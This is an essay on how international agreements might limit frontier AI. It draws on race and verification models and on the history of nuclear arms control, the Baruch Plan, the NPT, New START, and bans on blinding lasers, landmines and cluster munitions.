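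### How dangerous an unrestrained race would be

The value of P depends on how much safety the rivals give up to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and some maximum, and the team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it does not care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

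If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, up to a limit of 1, which means full precautions. With a maximum capability of 1, two teams with full enmity choose 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, it is 80%. Two teams with half as much enmity take full precautions.

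The two bitter rivals would gain from an agreement even if neither cared about anyone else. Each has a 25% chance of ending up with a working AI of its own, which would rise to 50% if both took full precautions.

The chance of disaster in this race rises from 50% to about 67% if the two rival teams learn their own capabilities, whether or not they also learn each other's. A weak team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close behind. This could be a problem for treaties, because each state would learn from inspections how advanced the other is.

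Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, show that knowing a rival's capability makes a race more dangerous only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. Otherwise, it makes the race safer than one in which each state knows only its own capability. States that learn they are close cut corners, while those that learn they are far apart compete less. An earlier model assumed that the team with the best score always wins, but in this one a better score only improves the odds.

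A wider gap between rivals can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how hostile they are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of great-power competition, a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarising related work, report that a larger gap increases the risk when hostility is high. Export controls that push China further behind could therefore make an accident more likely if they also made the rivals more hostile.

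All these models assume that precautions slow a team down and that no team can decline to build. The second assumption means they cannot predict whether states would accept a ban, though they do show how much states would gain from one.

### What inspectors would learn

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why rivals are often reluctant to let inspectors in, even if quick detection makes agreements stable. In its model, one state may arm in secret, while the other can monitor it and respond by arming or going to war. Inspections have to be thorough enough to deter cheating, but they may also reveal weaknesses unrelated to the agreement. If they reveal too much, the monitoring state will prefer to exploit what it has learned.

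Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that they endanger the inspected state's security. When no system of inspections can do both, none will satisfy both states. Saddam Hussein's Iraq, for example, obstructed inspectors after it had suspended its banned weapons programmes, because their visits could have helped the United States overthrow him.

In the model, rivals would always reach a deal if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state would discover cheating at once and be no worse off than without an agreement, and both sides would have saved the cost of an arms race until then. This result assumes that monitoring is cheap compared with arming, and that a state can arm only a little before its rival notices. A sudden leap in AI capability would violate the second assumption.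 The basic model lets only one side arm, but Coe and Vaynman get the same main results in their appendix when both can.

The conflict between transparency and security would be severe in a data centre. Inspectors looking for a banned training run might learn about military projects, the design of commercial models or the building's weak points. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) finds that even joint research on AI safety could expose secrets, speed up a rival's work or give somebody a chance to plant a backdoor. The paper considers research on verification one of the more suitable subjects for cooperation, so rivals might develop inspection tools together before they agree on a limit.

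Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that should make agreements easier. A neutral inspector trusted by both sides could report only whether a state was complying. Better satellites and other sensors could reduce the need for visits. Open societies are easier to monitor from outside, though this helps little with China.

### Technologies with civilian uses

The conflict is worst when a technology has many legitimate uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) classifies 24 military technologies by how deeply armies and economies depend on them and by how easily an observer can tell their military uses from their civilian ones.

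| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Best prospects for agreement (long-range missiles since 1970) | Possible with intelligence or restricted inspections (warships) |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Possible with intrusive inspections (nuclear technology) | Worst prospects (drones, cyber weapons, modern biotechnology) |

They call the last combination the "dead zone". Almost no agreements have emerged there, and the one exception, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. Drones also belong to this group, which fits the slow progress of the UN talks on autonomous weapons.

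Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone and attempts to control it to face "insurmountable challenges", because governments can hide what software is for and will not want to reveal algorithms that many other systems use. But this prediction goes beyond their evidence. They left out technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, yet they describe AI as an enabling technology. They also hold politics constant, so their classification shows how hard an agreement would be to verify, not how much governments might want one.

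Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence project would look quite different from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy, which would put it among the easiest cases. That might be true of a secret military project in its own facilities. But today companies use the same kinds of chips to train frontier models and serve customers, and they supply those models to the armed forces, so Vaynman and Volpe's classification fits frontier AI better for now.

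A technology's position can change, however. Military missiles became easier to distinguish from space rockets once the superpowers began keeping them in underground silos. A treaty that confined the largest training runs to declared data centres might do something similar for AI, though companies could no longer use the same chips for everything.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe recommend rules on behaviour instead of capability. Governments can often see the effects of an attack even when they could not have found the weapon beforehand. They acknowledge that under such rules a government can respond only after the damage. That would be too late with a superintelligence that nobody could stop.

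### A pause that becomes harder to maintain

Two recent models deal directly with agreements to limit AI. The simpler one, in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), treats an agreement as most stable when defecting first adds least to a state's chance of winning. The paper favours verification-based agreements, as long as nobody has compromised the mechanisms, because a defector would struggle to build a large lead.

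*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) also accounts for the cost of monitoring and the growth of computing power. In its model, a leading country and a follower six months behind face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to pause frontier AI. If monitors catch one country cheating in time, the other restarts its own programme.

In Gan's example, R is 2.5, T is 3.2 and P is 1. A country that cheats successfully therefore gains 0.7, while one that is caught loses 1.5. Because the loss is about twice the gain, a detection probability of about 32% is enough to deter cheating. But a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about 68% of the time. A government that wanted protection from a reckless rival would need much better monitoring.

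The pause becomes harder to maintain because both countries keep adding computing power. If the follower cheats at the start, it needs 12 months to match the leader's frozen capability, but after two years it needs only 5.7 months, so monitors have less time to detect the cheating and must work more intensively. Each country will pay for monitoring only as long as it costs less than the country gains from the agreement. In the example, the cost exceeds the gain after 18.9 months.

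| Change to the example | How long the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research, with verification | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot begin |

Gan tests the model on Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to pause frontier AI from 2035 to 2040. On these figures, a five-year pause would fail without better terms. Limiting the number of chips as well as their use might help, because in this model the follower's catch-up time shrinks only as computing power grows.

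The model also suggests that pauses are harder between equals. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If China closes the gap in chips, a pause will become harder to police.

A country in the position of the United States, with a six-month lead, could also pause alone for up to a year. This estimate rests on Gan's assumption that the follower learns much of what it knows from the leader, so the follower's progress slows as it catches up.

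These dates are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan chose the payoffs without evidence of what governments value, and the 12-month catch-up time comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The model also counts overtaking the paused leader as a decisive win for the follower, even though the leader in the same example restarts and still reaches the most advanced AI first. The only drawback of monitoring in the model is its financial cost. If inspections also exposed secrets, as Coe and Vaynman expect, a pause would be harder to sustain than the table suggests.

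### What a coalition could change

None of these models includes a coalition of middle powers, such as the countries that signed the Stubb-Støre call, but they can be used to explore what one could do. It could punish a state caught cheating, for example with sanctions. If this cut the cheat's later payoff in the repeated game from 1 to 0, the four-period threshold for d would fall from 0.84 to about 0.80. If the coalition instead helped to discover the cheating in two periods rather than four, the threshold would fall to 0.71. In this example, a coalition that tracked chips and shared intelligence would do more for an agreement than one that only threatened sanctions.

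Middle powers could also supply the neutral inspectors that Coe and Vaynman recommend. Washington and Beijing might each prefer inspectors from Singapore or Switzerland to the other's officials, though both would worry that some of the neutral inspectors were spies.

A coalition that built its own frontier AI would probably increase the risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues modeled a race to build AI and found that the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when there are three bitter rivals instead of two. They recommend encouraging teams to merge.

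A coalition with advanced technology could instead offer to share it. *The IAEA Solution* models a bargain in which a leader shares other technical discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue a dangerous one. Both keep the bargain out of self-interest, so no outside authority has to enforce it. But when being ahead is very valuable, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. The model has only one leader and one laggard, so it does not show whether a group of countries could agree on what to offer or stop its members from making separate deals.

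### States are not single actors

Every model here treats a state, or a team, as a single decision-maker with clear goals. In reality, a company may profit from winning a race even if its country would be safer without one, because it keeps much of the reward while everyone shares the danger. A president with two years left in office may care less about the distant future than the country's voters do. An army could run a project its government knows little about, in which case the government would break an agreement it had promised in good faith to keep.

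Researchers and companies in rival states can also cooperate. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together on AI more than researchers from any other pair of countries, even though their governments cooperate little. Scientists want expertise and companies want markets, whatever their leaders think of each other. These contacts could help both countries agree on how to test for dangerous capabilities, but they give neither government a way to bind the other.

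Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic politics obstructs arms control mainly because inspections are so difficult. Hawks in one country demand intrusive checks that the other cannot safely accept, and they would have less to object to if the checks revealed fewer secrets. This is plausible for politicians who fear cheating, but it does not explain opposition from a company that would lose money even under a perfectly verified ban, or from a president who rejects international oversight on principle.

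The uncertainty that follows a change of leader or social unrest can also lead adversaries to cooperate, according to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's 2026 book on arms control. A model with fixed payoffs would leave out both this opportunity and the risk that a new government abandons its predecessor's commitments.

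## The nuclear precedent, from scientists' petitions to inspections

Campaigners who want limits on AI often point to nuclear weapons, because Cold War rivals eventually accepted caps and inspections. As with AI, scientists warned of an arms race before most politicians took the idea seriously. The arms race happened anyway, and the agreements that later slowed it let the main competitors keep nuclear weapons.

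### Petitions from inside the bomb project

In June 1945, a month before the first atomic bomb test, seven Manhattan Project scientists at the University of Chicago sent the US government a secret report. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) warned in *The Franck Report* that neither secrecy nor control of uranium supplies could protect the United States for more than a few years. They thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years after the report.

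The seven scientists wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of other countries. They feared that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust an international agreement needed. They also considered two ways to enforce such an agreement. Resident inspectors could ration each country's uranium ore, which would prevent bombs but also rule out nuclear power. If countries trusted each other more, they could mine as much as they liked while inspectors accounted for every pound. Either way, they wrote, "no paper agreement can be sufficient", because no nation could stake its existence on other nations' signatures.

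These early advocates of an agreement also planned for a race. They advised the government to keep the bomb secret for longer if international control looked unlikely, so that the American lead could grow.

An official committee reviewed the question on 21 June and again saw no alternative to using the bomb. In July the physicist Leo Szilard, one of the seven, tried to reach President Harry Truman directly. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) and 69 colleagues asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. They argued that America's lead brought "the obligation of restraint". Neither Truman nor the secretary of war saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Szilard Petition*. Officials later sorted the signatories into "Important"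 and "Not Important" and noted when each had left the project, probably to retaliate against them.

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had fared no better in 1944, when he urged Franklin Roosevelt to open talks with the Soviet Union. Bohr left their meeting thinking he had made an impression, but according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), he had mainly led Roosevelt to suspect that he was a security risk. All these appeals went privately to officials, so, unlike today's open letters on AI, they could not put public pressure on anyone.

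### From the manifesto to the test ban

The next appeals were public. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, a warning about hydrogen bombs that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death that April. The manifesto urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully and scientists to meet and assess the danger. The scientists first met in 1957 in Pugwash, a Canadian fishing village. The Pugwash meetings gave Soviet and Western scientists a way to talk when their governments barely did, much as the International Dialogues on AI Safety now do for Chinese and Western researchers.

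In 1957, the American chemist Linus Pauling started an appeal to end nuclear testing. About 2,000 American scientists signed within two weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. In January 1958, Pauling gave the United Nations a petition signed by more than 9,000 scientists from over 40 countries.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. It allowed underground tests if the radioactive debris stayed within the testing country's borders (*The first nuclear test ban treaty*, Physics Today, 2009).

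Gunnar Jahn, who chaired the Norwegian Nobel Committee, gave the most direct testimony linking the scientists to the treaty. Presenting Pauling with the postponed 1962 peace prize, he asked whether anyone believed the treaty would have come about when it did without a scientist campaigning tirelessly for it (quoted in Abrams 2000, *Linus Pauling*). But Jahn was justifying his own committee's choice, and five and a half years had passed between the petition and the treaty. The three governments voluntarily stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon followed. A voluntary moratorium on AI could also end with one country resuming work and others following.

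Public fear of fallout was another cause, and it grew partly from the work of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. In 1954 he began studying the radioactivity from nuclear tests. His calculations showed that the United States had greatly understated it, and the press coverage increased public anger, according to the Arms Control Association. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 also contributed, because it brought the superpowers close to war and gave both leaders a reason to reduce tensions.

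The 1963 treaty also fitted what governments could detect. They could pick up explosions in the air or underwater without sending inspectors into each other's territory. Barth, a historian of science, explains that the treaty left out underground testing because the two superpowers had failed in 1959 to agree on how to detect small underground tests.

The scientists probably did more for the treaty by showing what fallout was doing to people than by signing petitions, though nobody can say how long the treaty would have taken without the petitions. For AI, the test ban suggests that rivals will first agree to stop what they can observe from outside and will continue whatever they can hide. The superpowers kept testing underground for decades. France and China stayed out of the treaty and tested in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

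In 1996 governments adopted a ban on all nuclear explosions. It still isn't in force, because several countries whose approval it requires have not ratified it, but its monitoring network is already operating. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the network, designed to have 300 sensor stations, detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Supporters of an AI treaty could likewise start building a monitoring system before a ban becomes binding.

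### The failure of the Baruch Plan

The most ambitious attempt to control nuclear weapons came in 1946, when only the United States had them. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, asked a group of experts to design a system of international control. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, was the most influential of them.

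The experts thought inspections would not be enough, so they wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own all uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still operate power stations, using fuel that the experts mistakenly believed could be made useless for weapons. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if the system collapsed, no country would gain a large advantage by seizing the plants on its territory.

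Acheson and Lilienthal's design would have made violations easier to recognise, because any government running its own enrichment plant would have been breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. Companies would lose far more if the largest AI training runs had to take place in jointly run facilities than they would have lost under the 1946 design, when governments controlled nearly all nuclear technology.

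Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report and revised it. He left mining and refining to private companies, and he wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, possibly including an atomic attack. Under his plan, no member of the UN Security Council could veto punishment. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

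Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan. The two governments disagreed most about which should make the first concession.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet resources, including uranium | A ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| American bombs | The United States would give them up at the end of the process, with no date | The United States would destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect |
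| Punishment | International, with no veto | Each country would punish violators under its own laws |
| Security Council veto | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its secrecy about its uranium and about its scientific progress. The American timetable would have made it give up both before Baruch decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto. The Soviet timetable was just as one-sided, because it would have disarmed the only country with bombs while leaving each government to police itself.

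Baruch's dispute over the veto mattered less than either side claimed, but he had made so much of it in public that he had little room to compromise. Wallace and Acheson pointed out that if a great power broke the agreement, other countries could respond as they chose, including by going to war, whatever the voting rules. Similarly, an AI treaty that denied the United States and China a veto over findings of cheating could not make other countries willing to confront them.

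In December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions amounted to a veto because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. According to the LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan*, the commission ended in 1952.

Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes would each probably have been enough to produce the failure. Joseph Stalin was already committed to building a Soviet bomb and opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Inspectors might have shown American bombers where to strike. Coe and Vaynman later modelled this conflict between transparency and security. The Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn expected any international authority to be "in reality, probably… American".

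Many American officials didn't want an agreement much either. They hoped the bomb would help them in negotiations over Europe, and they were sure of their lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet test in 1949 therefore surprised most American intelligence and military planners. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. Donald Trump's confidence that the United States leads China in AI by a year or more is a similar reason for not slowing down, and could prove equally mistaken.

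ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes the plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and recommends making it politically easier to do so. The plan also failed because each government feared it would be worse off halfway through the process. An AI agreement would therefore need stages in which both sides made comparable concessions at the same time, such as opening American and Chinese data centres to matching inspections.

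### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and how inspectors count

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 required much less of the great powers. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament in good faith. All other members promised never to acquire any, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

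The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Many governments feared that this would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. According to Baker, the nuclear powers eased this concern by volunteering to let the agency inspect their own commercial plants. American and Chinese AI companies would have the same worry if inspectors visited only their competitors.

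The IAEA's inspections resemble a financial audit. Each country declares its nuclear facilities and reports how much material each one holds, receives and sends out. Inspectors visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly somebody could turn the material into a weapon, and they make some visits at random. They count containers, measure radiation and take samples for analysis. Cameras and other equipment monitor the facilities between visits.

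Inspectors try to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics say a bomb could need as little as an eighth of these amounts.

A country could steal a lot of nuclear material from a few containers or a little from many. Inspectors look for large losses by making quick, rough measurements of many containers, and for small losses by measuring a random sample precisely. Suppose a country has taken a little from 10 of its 100 containers. If inspectors choose 20 at random, they have about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the 10. The IAEA aims for a detection rate of 90 to 95% for the most sensitive material. In 2022 it had about $150 million for verification worldwide, which is small compared with the cost of a large AI data centre.

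### What Iraq and North Korea exposed

The accounts worked well for the facilities they covered. As far as Baker could establish, no country has tried to take a significant quantity of material from a facility under these comprehensive safeguards. Countries that wanted a bomb instead built secret facilities.

Iraq came close to making nuclear weapons while it was an NPT member under regular inspection. Part of its secret programme operated in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. Other governments learned how far Iraq had got only after defeating it in the Gulf War of 1991. The negotiators of the original safeguards had assumed that intelligence agencies would find secret plants, and that most countries couldn't build them.

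The IAEA then wrote the Additional Protocol, which requires countries to declare more of their nuclear activities. It also lets inspectors visit suspicious sites that countries have not declared, with some exceptions, and test for traces of nuclear material. In Iran, inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared sites. But each country must accept the protocol separately, and many have not. The agency also depends on tips from national intelligence services to know where to look.

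Baker reports no known major failure of safeguards strengthened by the protocol. This record is encouraging but short, because few countries have tried to cheat under these safeguards, and it would not include a secret programme that went undetected.

Iraq's example implies that AI inspectors who only count chips in declared data centres would miss the most important violations. They would also need to know how many chips factories had made and where those chips had gone, and they would need the right to visit undeclared buildings. Negotiators should include such powers from the start, because adding them later requires each government's consent.

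North Korea exposed a weakness in enforcement. Soon after it accepted safeguards in 1992, inspectors found that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared. Years of diplomacy produced no lasting solution. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The inspectors had done their job, but the NPT sets no penalties. The IAEA can report a country to the Security Council, whose members then decide what to do. An AI treaty with the same arrangement could fail to stop cheating even if inspectors detected it. The treaty could reduce this risk by specifying the response in advance and requiring any country that withdrew to give up chips it had obtained as a member.

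### Limits between the superpowers

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections gradually. In 1972, when they signed their first agreements to limit nuclear missiles, the Soviet government refused inspections because it feared espionage, so each side relied mainly on satellites to monitor the other. In 1987 they banned a whole class of intermediate-range missiles and let inspectors check compliance. The 1991 START treaty extended inspections to long-range missiles, on which both countries depended most.

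New START, signed in 2010, allowed the United States and Russia each to deploy no more than 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspectors from each country counted the warheads on the other's individual missiles, while soft covers hid the warheads' design. This partly solved the problem of transparency, because inspectors learned the number of warheads but little else. Engineers would have to find an equivalent for AI, so that an inspector could confirm the size of a training run without seeing the model.

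The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in 2023 but promised to respect its limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than 50 years.

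Putin had offered to observe New START's limits for another year, but Trump called the treaty a "bad deal" that Russia was "grossly" violating. The American government had accused Russia of blocking inspections, but never of exceeding the limits, according to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. Trump also wanted a broader agreement that included China. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate" in 2026, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

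China refused to join, and a foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said it was "neither fair nor reasonable" to ask it to while its forces were so much smaller. The United States and Russia each have roughly 4,000 warheads, whereas experts expect China to have about 1,000 by 2030. In late September 2026 the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

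During the 15 years New START was in force, China's nuclear buildup changed what the United States wanted from the treaty. AI develops faster than nuclear arsenals, so an AI treaty between the United States and China might need a way to bring in new competitors within a year or two. China could also reject a treaty that froze the American lead in AI, just as it declined to join nuclear disarmament talks in 2026 on the grounds that its arsenal was much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

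### A ban without the nuclear powers

Governments without nuclear weapons eventually wrote their own ban, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. They adopted it at the UN in July 2017, and it entered into force in January 2021, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. Its members may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let others station them on their territory.

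The treaty has 75 parties and another 26 signatories, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Its first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026. The president of the General Assembly, Khalilur Rahman, told delegates he expected the world's arsenals to grow, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). PeaceLink's *Proibizione armi nucleari* reports that the parties agreed to create a voluntary scheme to match communities harmed by nuclear weapons with donors. PeaceLink belongs to the campaign for the treaty. The campaign's director, Melissa Parke, says the treaty increases pressure on the nuclear powers.

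So far that pressure has not reduced their arsenals. But the treaty does keep its members from hosting other countries' weapons, and it can help survivors. An AI treaty among middle powers would likewise bind only its members.

### How far the comparison holds

Nuclear materials and frontier AI differ in ways that would make some parts of a ban easier to enforce and others harder.

| | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Consequence for enforcement |
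|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Many countries have uranium or nuclear plants, but enrichment is difficult | A few companies make the most advanced chips | Suppliers could cut off violators, until other countries learn to make the chips |
| Visibility | Explosions and enrichment leave traces that instruments can detect | Permitted and banned work can look alike from outside a data centre | Inspectors need access to the hardware or its records |
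| Civilian value | Uncertain and confined to a few places in the 1940s | Already large and spread across the economy | Broad limits would be costly, so rules would have to target the largest systems |
| Private ownership | Governments ran the early programmes | Companies build most frontier models | Each government must bind its own companies, and inspectors must protect trade secrets |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own nuclear material | Anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it | Inspectors must act before or during training |

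Baker, who did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, makes the most detailed case for the analogy. He considers only AI that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. Inspectors could adapt the IAEA's accounting methods to these chips, which could have built-in mechanisms to record what they had done. He roughly estimates that inspecting large data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less. Governments might object to revealing where their data centres are, but the superpowers told each other where their nuclear missile bases were.

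Baker's optimism depends on engineers first developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and on governments having a limited inspection system that they could expand later. All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones, which supports starting with modest checks, perhaps carried out by the international institution proposed in the Stubb-Støre call. But Baker deals only with verification, and the Baruch Plan failed mainly for other reasons.

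*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) takes the opposite view. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can repeat and compare with an objective standard. Nobody has an equivalent way to tell whether an AI system will cause harm, and attempts to read a model's internal workings are not yet conclusive. This is a serious problem for a ban on behaviours such as deception or self-replication. It matters less for a limit on computing power, which is only a proxy for danger but does not require inspectors to understand the model.

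Zaidi and Dafoe point to a difference between nuclear weapons and AI that better inspections would not remove. Once a nuclear power can survive an attack and still retaliate, more bombs add little to its security, so it gives up little by accepting a cap. AI has no obvious point beyond which improvements add little. A government that expects every improvement to bring further military and economic advantages gives up much more by stopping.

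By the time governments discussed control, people had also seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima. The AI break-ins of 2026 alarmed politicians but killed nobody, and the danger from superintelligence remains a prediction. Zaidi and Dafoe still find some encouragement in the 1940s, because fear of a new technology made radical proposals respectable and one became official American policy. They warn that such support can be "tenuous and cynical". Baruch and his advisers, for example, backed international control only as long as it did not require substantial compromises from the United States.

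A ban on superintelligence would resemble the Baruch Plan more than the NPT, because the leading countries would have to accept it themselves, which none of the lasting nuclear agreements required. But nobody has built a superintelligence, so no government would have to give one up and trust its rivals to do the same. Countries would again dispute who disarms first only if the treaty also required them to give up chips or models they already had.

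## Other weapons bans, and statistical studies of whether treaties work

The nuclear agreements that lasted let their most powerful members keep nuclear weapons. Campaigners want to ban superintelligence outright, as five modern treaties have banned other weapons.

| Ban | Who led | Main military powers | Checks on compliance | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union | Joined | None; members can complain to the UN Security Council | The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme |
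| Chemical weapons, 1993 | The United States and the Soviet Union, in talks with other states | Joined | International inspections | Members destroyed their declared stocks; Syria used gas after joining |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Sweden, Switzerland and the ICRC | Joined | None | Armies have largely complied |
| Landmines, 1997 | Canada and campaign groups | United States, Russia, China and India stayed out | Members report on their own stocks | Members destroyed over 55 million mines; five left in 2025 and 2026 |
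| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Norway and campaign groups | United States, Russia, China and India stayed out | Members report on their own stocks | Over 100 countries joined; Lithuania left in 2025 |

### Blinding lasers

The ban on blinding lasers is the closest precedent for prohibiting a weapon before armies depend on it. Sweden and Switzerland took up the idea in 1986. Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four expert meetings on the medical, technical and legal questions. It used the findings to persuade governments privately rather than shame them in public. CCW members adopted the ban in October 1995.

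The countries negotiating the ban on blinding lasers disagreed mainly about its scope. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of war. The United States at first opposed any ban. Like Britain, it later wanted to cover only weapons designed to blind people permanently, and the American view prevailed. Armies can therefore still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind an enemy temporarily.

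In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) attribute much of the ban's success to this narrow scope. Dazzlers also put soldiers out of action, so armies lost little by giving up the crueller weapon. Governments would accept a ban on superintelligence as easily only if they believed that less capable AI could do nearly everything they wanted.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

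Most armies already owned landmines and considered them useful, so campaigners had to change governments' minds about an ordinary weapon. The ICRC and other groups gathered figures from field hospitals and published photographs of people who had lost limbs. Campaigners also cited studies that questioned how much mines helped in battle.

In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on mines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to write a ban outside the CCW. Only states that supported a ban could vote, and a two-thirds majority could settle disputes, so opponents could not block the text. The governments finished in 14 months. A decade later Norway led similar talks on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Both campaigns left the CCW after one failed attempt, according to World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning 'Killer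 Robots'*.

The landmine treaty achieved a great deal even though the countries with the largest armies did not join. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 94 countries have destroyed their stocks and 32 have cleared all their known mined land. These figures come from *Landmine Monitor*, the yearly report of a campaign that Human Rights Watch co-founded, but it also lists the treaty's failures. Greece and Ukraine still hold stocks they should have destroyed.

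Casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from roughly 25,000 a year in 1999 to 3,300 in 2013, according to Último Segundo's *A volta das minas terrestres* (2026). The mine ban treaty probably explains only part of the decline, because some wars also ended in those years. By 2025 the number had risen to at least 6,929, including 1,891 in Myanmar, which never joined the treaty.

### The European withdrawals

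No country left the landmine treaty in its first 25 years. Then Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew, citing the threat from Russia, as Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* reports. Lithuania's exit took effect on 27 December 2025 and Finland's on 10 January 2026, according to UNN's *Finland officially withdrew from the Ottawa Convention*. Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the cluster-munition treaty, in March 2025.

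Most of these governments want landmines as well as the legal freedom to use them. According to Human Rights Watch, Poland appears to be producing or developing them already, and Finland, Latvia and Lithuania have said they intend to develop or acquire them. In December 2025 a Polish deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, told Reuters that Poland would make landmines for the first time since the Cold War. When Poland's exit took effect in February 2026, Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the army would be able to mine the eastern border within 48 hours. Lithuania plans to spend hundreds of millions of euros on landmines.

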